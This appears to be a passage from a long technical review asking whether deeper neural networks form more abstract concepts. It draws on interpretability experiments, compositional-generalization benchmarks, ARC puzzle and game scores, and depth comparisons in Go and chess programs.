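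Individual units in a language model tend to do several unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts. It consists of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others. Dallas features activated Texas features, while the word "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activated features for saying "Austin".

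The substitute only approximates the model, so the diagram was a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for saying a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for saying a capital and left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital directly, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
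- Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The last result is the most convincing because, if the model had simply connected Dallas with Austin, changing the state in between shouldn't have produced the new state's capital. The changes in the answer are also stronger evidence than the changes in other features, some of which follow automatically from how the researchers intervened.

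This is abstraction in the multi-step sense, because a later step depends on "Texas", which appears nowhere in the sentence. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that worked alongside the two-step route, so a model can use both memorization and reasoning. They say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. The experiment shows that a language model can compute this way, but it doesn't establish that it usually does.

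### One concept, many uses

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), examined whether different computations share the same intermediate concepts. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated which direction in the residual stream makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts so that the direction for "France", for example, captures a general readiness to mention France rather than its role in one sentence. This method also gives readable results at some middle layers where the logit lens's output is garbled.

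The researchers then replaced the France direction in the stream with the one for China, making the same change for every question. In the France example, the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the right new answer the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and the failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept had been only weakly present.

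With a success rate of 40–53%, the mechanism is far from universal. But when it works, several different operations use the same representation as input, which wouldn't happen if the model had only learned a set of unrelated habits. This is a step towards the reusable rules that Marcus wanted, although looking up the capital of a familiar country is not the same as applying a rule that is new to the model.

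Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the Dallas kind of test on a larger scale. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps gave the expected answer in 54% of trials with the smallest model and 70% with the two larger ones. The spider direction might have contained a trace of the number 8, so that swapping it changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers swapped the answers themselves and found that these swaps took effect later in the network, by a median of about 17%. The model was evidently using the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

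These experiments also measured a weakness of probing, which is that most of what a probe detects can contribute little to the model's reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers derived a probe for the unspoken concept by averaging the model's activity over other texts that implied it. They then split the probe into a part made of these verbalizable directions and a remainder. The verbalizable part typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the verbalizable part fixed.

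A model can represent a concept it could put into words without using that concept for the task at hand. While a model processed a Spanish passage, researchers could read the word "Spanish" in its middle layers whatever the task. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in those layers changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same replacement.

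The readouts were mostly noise up to about 38% of the way through the network. From there to about 92% they corresponded to ideas related to the passage, and in the last layers to the next token. The boundary at 38% doesn't seem to be an artefact of the method, because Gurnee and colleagues found a change at about the same point without using the verbalizable directions. When they blended the initial encodings of two countries, early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about that point the internal state settled close to one country or the other.

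All this content accounts for at most 10% of the residual stream's variance, by their estimate. Measures that compare whole internal states, such as the linear maps that Csordás and colleagues fitted between two Qwen models, could therefore easily miss a change in it. Ordinary test scores can miss it too. Suppressing the verbalizable content cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Gromov and colleagues' pruned models had also held up well.

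Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which gives some support to the method but little evidence about how common these shared concepts are.

### Do harder problems need later layers after all?

Csordás and colleagues looked for step-by-step use of layers in Llama and didn't find it, since harder problems didn't use later layers. The most direct challenge to this finding comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who found such step-by-step use in Claude Opus 4.5 when it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. At the final token before the answer, 21 was the first value to reach the top of the readout, around 71% of the way through the model. The next value, 42, followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 appeared only in the last layers.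 Interventions confirmed that the model was using these values at those depths.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Csordás and colleagues found that erasing a number at its own position in the text stopped affecting the output about halfway through the model. By then, attention could have copied all the numbers to the final token, where the erasure would not affect the remaining steps. Their depth score measures effects on future tokens, so it would also largely miss computation used to predict the very next one. And most of their analysis used school mathematics problems with worked solutions, where a model can write down an intermediate result such as 21 and doesn't need to hold it in its middle layers while it computes 42.

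The depth score averages over a whole solution, so an extra step that uses eight percent of the depth at a single token would barely change it. Curth and colleagues avoided this averaging and did find that some larger models used more layers on harder questions.

Later layers can build on intermediate results from earlier ones, and in some cases they demonstrably do. The findings conflict only on how often this happens, and on that question Csordás and colleagues' broader measurements are stronger evidence than a handful of well-chosen circuits, even though the measurements come from different models. The sum also suggests where a single pass would run out of depth. Its last step finished in the final layers, so a longer calculation would have to start earlier, use fewer layers per step, or continue in written text. Lengthening the sum one operation at a time and recording where each value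 appears would show which of these happens.

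## Tests of whether networks learn abstract rules

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned its "Texas" features from text, without anyone labelling the intermediate step. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) had argued that a learner working alone would rarely find concepts of this kind. He defined a high-level abstraction as a concept that only a deep structure can compute efficiently, by applying several different transformations in sequence. One of his examples is "Riemann integral", because the situations that bring it to mind look nothing alike.

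Gradient descent sometimes reaches a point where no small step helps much. Bengio called this an effective local minimum, because training gets stuck there even if a better solution exists. The deep networks of the time seemed to get stuck this way more than shallow ones. He inferred that if abstract concepts need depth, and depth makes learning get stuck, a single brain is unlikely to discover them by chance. He argued that people learn such concepts because other people give them hints. For example, a parent who points at an animal and names it is in effect indicating what some higher layer in the child's brain should respond to.

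On this account, the abstraction plateau comes from training rather than from the architecture. If that is right, hints about the intermediate concepts should remove the plateau.

### The Pentomino task

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) built a task to test the prediction. Each image has 64 × 64 black or white pixels and contains three small shapes made of squares, like Tetris pieces. The network has to answer 1 if all three have the same shape and 0 otherwise. Each shape may appear at either of two sizes and in any of four rotations, so the network has to recognize the shapes before it compares them, because comparing pixels isn't enough.

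Their main network has two parts. The lower part processes each of the 64 blocks of the image separately, using the same weights for every block, and passes on 11 numbers per block. The upper part combines these numbers into a single answer. In the version with hints, the researchers trained the lower part to name the shape in each block, or to report that the block was empty. In the version without hints, they gave the same structure only the final answer. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) list these test errors in the final version of the paper, where guessing gives 50%:

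| Method | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fully connected network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Convolutional network | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

Ordinary networks made no errors when the researchers replaced the pixels with a code that listed each block's shape, rotation and size separately. Since the networks could easily compare shapes that were already identified, the difficulty was in learning to recognize and compare them at the same time.

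The two-part network needed hints for only one pass through the training images. Its test error after that pass was still 39%, but when the researchers removed the hints and continued training on the final answer alone, the error reached zero within 18 more passes. The network could therefore represent the solution, and ordinary training could find it from a good starting point.

The results fit Bengio's hypothesis less well in another respect. Without hints, the two-part network got every training image right at all three dataset sizes, so it wasn't stuck at a high training error, but the solutions it found didn't carry over to new images. Overfitting doesn't fully explain this failure, because a similar network that saw about a million images, each only once, still had an error of 27.5%.

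### What changed without hints

The claim that networks need hints weakened quickly. In the 2013 conference abstract, Gülçehre and Bengio stated that all the other algorithms did no better than chance. By July of that year, they were reporting results much better than chance without hints, and a larger version of the two-part network eventually reduced the error to 6.7%.

Five years later, Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task without hints or the two-part structure. They used a fully connected network whose hidden layers had 32, 64, 12, 32 and 8 units, with about 98.5% fewer parameters than the earlier model. The other changes were general improvements to training, including batch normalization and better starting weights. The network reached 100% accuracy with 486,000 training images. Its error was about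 1% on the same amount of data that had previously given an error of 6.7%. A reproduction of the original network also began to make progress when they trained it for more than a thousand passes.

The apparent ceiling came mostly from the training methods of 2013, much as 56-layer plain networks failed because of how people trained them. Hints did help the network learn from fewer images, which is a useful claim but a weaker one than Bengio's.

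Ramapuram and Webb then tested a harder problem, the All-Pairs task, in which a network must decide whether all the symbols in an image pair off with a symbol of the same kind. With eight symbols drawn from four kinds, a 34-layer ResNet averaged 78.8% accuracy and an 18-layer one 71.1%, but the 18-layer network's accuracy varied so much between runs that the gap could be chance. Two VGG networks with 16 and 19 layers stayed at about 50%. The researchers' own network, with under a million parameters, reached 100% by adding up how strongly each part of the image matches a set of learned types, which amounts to counting the symbols. Using an operation suited to the problem improved accuracy far more than adding layers to a standard design.

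Neither task fully tests whether a network has learned a reusable rule, because the test images contain the same kinds of shapes as the training images. A network could therefore solve Pentomino perfectly without being able to compare three shapes it had never seen.

### New combinations of familiar words

Lake and Baroni designed their 2018 test, SCAN, to check whether networks can apply a learned rule to new cases. A network has to translate short commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training set includes "jump" only on its own, but uses other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". Someone who understands "twice" can work out "jump twice" immediately, but the best recurrent network got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

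In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Lake and Baroni revisited their earlier result by changing how they trained a small standard transformer. In each training episode, the words had different meanings, and the network had to infer them from a few examples before carrying out new commands. Memorizing the meaning of "jump" didn't help, because it changed between episodes. This method, called meta-learning, brought accuracy on the "jump" commands above 99%. The network still failed when commands required longer outputs than those in training, or when sentences had unfamiliar structures.

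Meta-learning gave the network practice in combining words, which fixed the original failure without adding depth. For this kind of rule, the failure therefore came from the training rather than the architecture. Marcus had used the 2018 result as evidence that deep learning lacks such rules.

### Depth and new sentences at a fixed size

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues tested whether adding layers helps, which SCAN doesn't show. They trained language models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, varying the number of layers within each size. They first trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts.

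To add layers without increasing the total number of weights, the researchers shrank the feed-forward part of each layer and kept the residual stream's width and the attention part the same. This method differs from the one in *DepthBench* and reaches its limit sooner. If the number of layers doubles, a layer of width d can have only 6d² weights instead of the usual 12d². Attention still takes 4d², so the feed-forward part drops from 8d² to 2d², a quarter of its original size. If the number of layers triples, each layer can have only 4d² weights, and attention uses all of them.

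The best depth for predicting text was 5 layers at the smallest model size, 12 at the middle size and 24 at the largest. The first few layers brought most of the improvement. Perplexity began to rise once the feed-forward part became narrower than the residual stream, which happens just beyond the doubling in the example. The worse results in the deepest models therefore reflect the narrowing of the feed-forward part to make room for more layers.

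The main test of new combinations was COGS, in which a model translates an English sentence into a formal description of who did what to whom. It tests two kinds of generalization. In lexical generalization, a familiar word appears in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object when the training data had it only as a subject. In structural generalization, the sentence has a new structure, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

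Deeper models generally did better on COGS, but accuracy levelled off at 4 to 6 layers. It levelled off at 2 to 4 layers on a version of COGS with simpler formal descriptions and on a set of questions about US geography. Results were less regular on a fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones, though the deepest models still did better than the shallowest.

Accuracy levelled off at the same depths in larger models as in smaller ones, although the larger models used many more layers when predicting text. The two versions of COGS contain the same linguistic phenomena, but the one with simpler answers needed fewer layers. Both findings suggest that accuracy stopped rising because the tasks didn't require more depth, not because the models had reached the most abstract concept they could form.

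Petty and colleagues then separated lexical from structural novelty and found that depth improved compositional generalization almost entirely in the lexical cases. Depth helped models put familiar words into familiar sentence patterns, but it barely helped them build new patterns. Even deep models of the largest size consistently failed on new structures.

They also checked whether deeper models generalized better only because they were better language models. They stopped pretraining the deeper models when their perplexity matched that of a shallower model, then trained both on COGS. Among models with 134 million parameters, the deeper ones still generalized better, up to about six layers, so better language modeling does not fully explain the benefit of depth.

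The flat results on new structures are the most direct evidence for an abstraction plateau among these experiments. As one would expect from such a plateau, greater depth improved performance on familiar patterns, but the models still failed on unfamiliar ones. However, the comparison of lexical and structural cases rests on one run per condition, and the largest model had 374 million parameters. The training data also did little to favor the general rule, because a model that handles only the amount of nesting it has seen fits those data as well as one that handles any amount. Adding layers does not change this, but different training might.

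### Longer chains of reasoning

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a more favourable result for depth with a task that needs many steps. They generated school-style mathematics problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom and the number of classrooms in each school. To keep the arithmetic easy, they used only the whole numbers from 0 to 22, wrapping back to 0 after 22. They trained models from scratch on these problems with step-by-step solutions.

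Because the researchers generated all the data, they could rule out memorized solutions. They kept the solution patterns used in testing out of the training data, and they also tested the models on longer problems than those in training. In one set, training problems needed at most 15 operations and test problems needed up to 23. In a harder set, the limits were 21 and 32. A 12-layer model reached 99% accuracy on new problems of the trained lengths and still did well on longer ones, although accuracy fell to around 80% on the hardest.

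The model applied a procedure to longer problems than any it was trained on, so it passed a fairly demanding test of whether it had learned a reusable rule. The result doesn't show that the model could use the procedure outside this artificial kind of problem.

A model with 16 layers and a width of 576 solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920. Ye and colleagues describe the shallow model as twice as large, but the difference may be greater. The usual formula for the number of parameters in a model's layers, N ≈ 12 × L × d², where L is the number of layers and d is the width, gives about 177 million for the shallow model and 64 million for the deep one.

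Depth mattered even though both models wrote out their steps, which are supposed to stand in for layers. Written steps don't replace the planning a model has to do before it starts writing. Suppose that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question is about Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and leaves out E. To do this, a model has to work backwards from Y to find what Y depends on. In a long problem, this means tracing a long chain of dependencies before writing the first word of the solution.

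Ye and colleagues found signs of such planning inside the 12-layer model. At the end of the question, a probe could tell with about 95% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the problem's length, whether the answer required a given quantity. The same probe did badly on an untrained model, so the information came from training. In a modified test, the model sometimes included an unnecessary quantity in a correct solution. The probe had usually already marked that quantity as necessary, which suggests that the mistake was in the plan. Probes show only correlation, but this correlation extends to the model's particular errors, which is more convincing than high accuracy alone.

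The comparison shows that 16 layers beat 4, but not how far the benefit of depth extends, such as whether 100 layers would beat 50. With a width of 1,920, the 4-layer model has an aspect ratio (width divided by depth) of 480, which makes it far wider relative to its depth than any ordinary language model.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict Petty and colleagues' advice to make transformers shallower than usual to save time. Much of this apparent conflict comes from a difference between the tasks. Putting "hedgehog" in a new role takes few sequential steps. Tracing dependencies takes more steps as the chain gets longer, and theory predicts that depth should help there. Training data may explain why Ye and colleagues' models coped with longer problems while Petty and colleagues' models failed on deeper nesting. The mathematics problems came from a generator that could produce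 billions of different solution patterns, whereas the COGS training data covers a fixed and narrow range of structures. Neither group varied the diversity of the training data and the depth together, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### A puzzle with an unfamiliar rule

All these experiments train a model on the kind of rule they later test. Chollet's ARC puzzles remove most of that help by using a different rule in each puzzle. Real ARC puzzles are coloured grids, but a made-up example with a single row of squares shows the idea. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty square:

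| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 2 2 0 5 0 | 2 2 2 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 4 0 7 7 0 | 0 0 0 7 7 0 |
| Test | 9 0 0 8 8 8 | ? |

The rule "Keep the block on the left" fits the first example but not the second. The rule "Keep the longest block and erase the rest" fits both and gives 0 0 0 8 8 8 for the test.

"Keep the colour that fills the most squares" also fits both examples and gives the same answer. The two rules give different answers only on a row such as 6 0 6 0 6 0 3 3, where the longest block is the pair of 3s and the most common colour is 6. A solver can therefore get the test right without identifying any objects in the row. Counting correct answers can't reveal this unless some of the puzzles have different answers under the two rules.

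### Right answers and intended rules

ConceptARC, a set of 480 tasks, tests each concept many times because a solver that has grasped a concept should be able to handle all its variations. Its designers grouped the tasks around simple concepts, such as inside and outside, top and bottom, or same and different, and kept them easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early results of 91% for people, 52% for the winning program from a public ARC competition, and 25% for GPT-4.

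Later models do far better. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state its rule in words, and human judges assessed the rules. The models did the tests both with and without access to Python, a programming language they could use to check their ideas.

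When the models received the grids as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on surface features considerably more often than people's did and captured the intended concept less often. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy dropped sharply, but many of their rules were still right. In those cases, they had apparently identified the concept but failed to draw the correct grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract with text grids and understated it with images.

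A model, like a person, may state a different rule from the one it used to reach its answer. The human comparison is also incomplete, because the earlier study collected people's rules only for tasks they had solved. Still, a high score on ARC is weaker evidence than it appears that a model used the intended concept, and the made-up puzzle shows how easily a shortcut can produce the right grid.

The same study suggests that training strongly affects scores. Three models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B) scored much lower than the reasoning models.

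### From still puzzles to games

ARC Prize has released two harder versions of the test. The first, ARC-AGI-2, still uses static grids. Leading models scored below 10% when it was released in March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 54% that December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games. An agent receives no instructions and has to explore each game to discover its rules and goal, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, it put the best score of any leading model at 0.5%. In July, it put the best score at about 30%, by Claude Opus 5.

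In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it carries over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both:

| Harness | What carries over between moves | GPT-6 Astra's score | Cost of the run |
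|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning state, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

Only scores from the same harness are comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

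Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize, and turned what it observed into compact logical rules written in its own shorthand. If those rules guided its play, Astra had something close to what Marcus had said such systems lacked. The Breakout program he criticized couldn't cope with a moved paddle, whereas Astra has to work out what the objects in a game do.

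### What the scores can and cannot refute

These results refute the claim that systems built on deep networks can't learn and apply rules they haven't practised, and any prediction that such systems would stay near their 2024 or 2025 scores. Beger and colleagues' warning about shortcuts applies less to a game with several levels, because a wrong rule is likely to fail eventually. The warning still matters, since similar games in the training data could make an unfamiliar one easier.

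The scores don't refute the claim that layers stop adding abstraction at some depth, because nobody obtained them by changing depth alone. Successive models from the same company can differ in size, training data, amount of reinforcement learning and length of written reasoning. On the earlier tests, some systems also search through many candidate answers or write programs to check them. A higher score could come from any of these changes, so even if the newest model has more layers, we can't tell how much they contributed.

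In the harness comparison, Astra has the same weights and number of layers in both runs, so depth cannot explain the 37-percentage-point difference in its scores. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. A network that is capable of learning a game can therefore score low in the Standard harness because it loses information about earlier moves.

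## What made Go and chess programs improve so sharply

Developers of Go programs have published comparisons that change only part of a program, but nobody has published such comparisons for the models that play ARC-AGI-3. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts that for years the best Go programs played like strong amateurs, and experts thought grandmaster strength was at least ten years away. Then in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. AlphaGo combined deep networks with tree search, which explores possible future moves before choosing one.

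AlphaGo's first networks learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, starts from random play and learns only by playing itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that it uses no human games because human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes the method and reports the main measurements.

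### How AlphaGo Zero works

A single network takes in the last eight board positions and produces two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time:

1. From the current position, it follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated.
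2. It runs the network once on that position and stores the policy and the value.
3. It passes the value back along the path, updating the average value of each move on it and adding one to each move's visit count.

In step 1, the program picks the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average value so far and

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the policy gave the move, and c is a constant. The bonus U favours moves that the policy likes and that the search has rarely tried. Here is an invented example with three moves, 100 visits so far and c = 1:

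| Move | P | Visits | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 7 | −0.20 | 0.125 | −0.075 |

The next simulation tries B, even though A looks slightly better so far. If B leads to good positions, its average rises and it gets more visits. Suppose after 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, A has 320 visits, B 1,200 and C 80. The visit shares are then 20%, 75% and 5%, and B is the search's top move instead of the policy's first choice.

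Those shares become the training target. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its policy moves towards 20%, 75% and 5% in that position, and its value moves towards the game's final result. The loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result (1 or −1), v is the predicted value, π is a move's visit share and p is its probability under the policy. In the example, the second part falls from 1.12 to 0.69 if the policy comes to match the search exactly.

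The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself in each round, and training uses the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, a new version plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The network keeps the same number of layers but learns to immediately suggest moves that its predecessor found only by searching. A search guided by the improved network then finds even better moves.

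After 36 hours of training, the first AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), yet the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Since the two networks had the same layers, the difference in strength came from what they trained on.

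### Two gains of about 600 points

Go researchers measure strength in Elo points. A player with a lead of D points should score about

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, which is 76% for a lead of 200 points, 91% for 400 and 97% for 600.

Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same two million self-play games to find out how much the design mattered. Two used 12 plain convolutional layers, as in the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, and two used 20 residual blocks. In each pair, one design had separate networks for policy and value, and the other had a single combined network. All four then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move.

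The residual design added over 600 points. But its 20 blocks contain 39 layers, so the change also more than tripled the depth. It raised the number of weights per network from roughly 7 million to 23 million, since each layer has about 590,000 (3 × 3 × 256 × 256). Testing a 12-layer residual network or a 39-layer plain one would have helped to separate these causes. In image networks tested by Kaiming He and colleagues, residual connections made almost no difference to accuracy at 18 layers but a large difference at 34, which suggests that depth and residual connections work together.

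Combining policy and value in one network added about another 600 points, with no extra depth and about half the weights. Silver and colleagues credit part of this gain to speed, since a single network lets the program evaluate more positions in five seconds. They think the more important reason is that learning both tasks pushes the network towards features that serve both. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners.

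The evidence that depth helped is therefore real but mixed with other changes, and a change unrelated to depth was worth about as much.

### Twenty blocks and forty

DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero. People often cite it as evidence that doubling the depth made the program much stronger, but depth was one of several differences:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
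| Layers in those blocks | 39 | 79 |
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Positions used in training | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |

The researchers also retuned the search for the second run. Even the size of the combined gain is uncertain, because they entered only the 40-block program in their final tournament, where it reached 5,185 Elo. The larger network predicted professional moves somewhat better (51.3% against 49.0%), but the network trained on human games showed that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to strength.

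In *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go*, Cazenave (2021) trained residual networks with 20 and 40 blocks on the same games, played by KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. The 20-block network predicted KataGo's moves with 55.12% accuracy and the 40-block network with 55.21%. The deeper network was very slightly worse at predicting winners and evaluated 36% fewer positions per second, so a program with a fixed thinking time would search fewer positions with it.

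The apparent depth plateau at 20 blocks holds only under these conditions. Cazenave trained on about 250 million positions, a small fraction of the number used to train DeepMind's larger network, and a deeper network may need more. The plateau also depended on the design. His MobileNets, which split each convolution into steps that need less computation, kept improving with depth. At a width of 64, accuracy rose from 53.98% with 16 blocks to 55.94% with 32, 56.98% with 48, 57.77% with 64 and 58.21% with 80. The gains shrank with each additional 16 blocks.

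Extra depth still has to compete with extra width. These four MobileNets run at roughly similar speeds:

| Blocks | Width | Parameters | Batches per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 224 | 10.1 million | 15.9 | 58.01% |
| 32 | 128 | 6.8 million | 17.7 | 58.56% |
| 48 | 96 | 5.9 million | 16.6 | 58.51% |
| 80 | 64 | 4.5 million | 16.2 | 58.21% |

The 32-block network is both the fastest and the most accurate. Cazenave concluded that depth and width should grow together, with a width about 2.7 to 6 times the number of blocks, but he had too few networks to say whether that range holds for larger ones. The differences in the table are small, and changing the design helped far more. A 32-block MobileNet with a width of 160 reached 59.26% and ran at about the same speed as the 40-block residual network.

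### The same network with and without search

One comparison in the 2017 paper holds depth completely fixed. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in their tournament without its search, so that it just played the move with the highest probability:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
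| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Adding search to the same network, with the same weights, raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. That gap is too large to check by direct play, but the formula works well for smaller ones. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which predicts a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games.

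Even without search, the network came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, a program that searched with 176 graphics chips. Some of that skill still came from search, because the network was trained to match search results. The 2,130 points measure only what search adds during play, not what it added during training, so subtracting them from the total doesn't give the contribution of depth.

Chess shows the same pattern. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas:

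| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The value-only players try each legal move and pick the one that leads to the best-looking position, so they already look one move ahead. Adding the full search still raised their ratings by 440 to 480 points. These ratings come from a different game and a different pool of players, so the gap can't be compared directly with the one in Go.

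### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15 billion examples. They trained transformers to predict those estimates. Memorizing positions wouldn't help much, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before, and only about 1% of the test puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

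Their largest model, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap. People resign lost positions that programs play on, the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and programs may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the tournament, the model finished 559 points behind Leela with search. It took 57 milliseconds a move on a specialized chip, while Leela's search took 116.

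To test depth, the researchers trained small models of about 9 million parameters, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the size the same:

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

They concluded that depth matters but that its benefit levels off at around 16 layers. Puzzle accuracy nearly doubles between 4 and 8 layers, which marks a critical depth. But the 4-layer model did much worse than the 2-layer one, which no account of depth predicts. All the models used the same training settings, so the 4-layer run may have gone badly.

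The top of the curve is also uncertain, because with 1,000 puzzles the gap between 16 and 32 layers is small enough to be chance. Even if the gap is real, it shows the effect of trading width for depth in a small model, and a larger model might be wide enough to give up some width without harm.

The three main models give a rough idea of how much extra depth helps when width isn't reduced. The 9-million-parameter model has 8 layers and a width of 256. The next model also has 8 layers but a width of 1,024, and it rated 234 points higher. The largest keeps that width and has 16 layers, and it rated another 40 points higher, with a margin of error of about 15 points on each rating. Doubling the depth of a strong chess network therefore brought only a modest gain, though the two steps aren't a fair comparison of width and depth, because the first multiplied the number of parameters by 15 and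 the second only doubled it.

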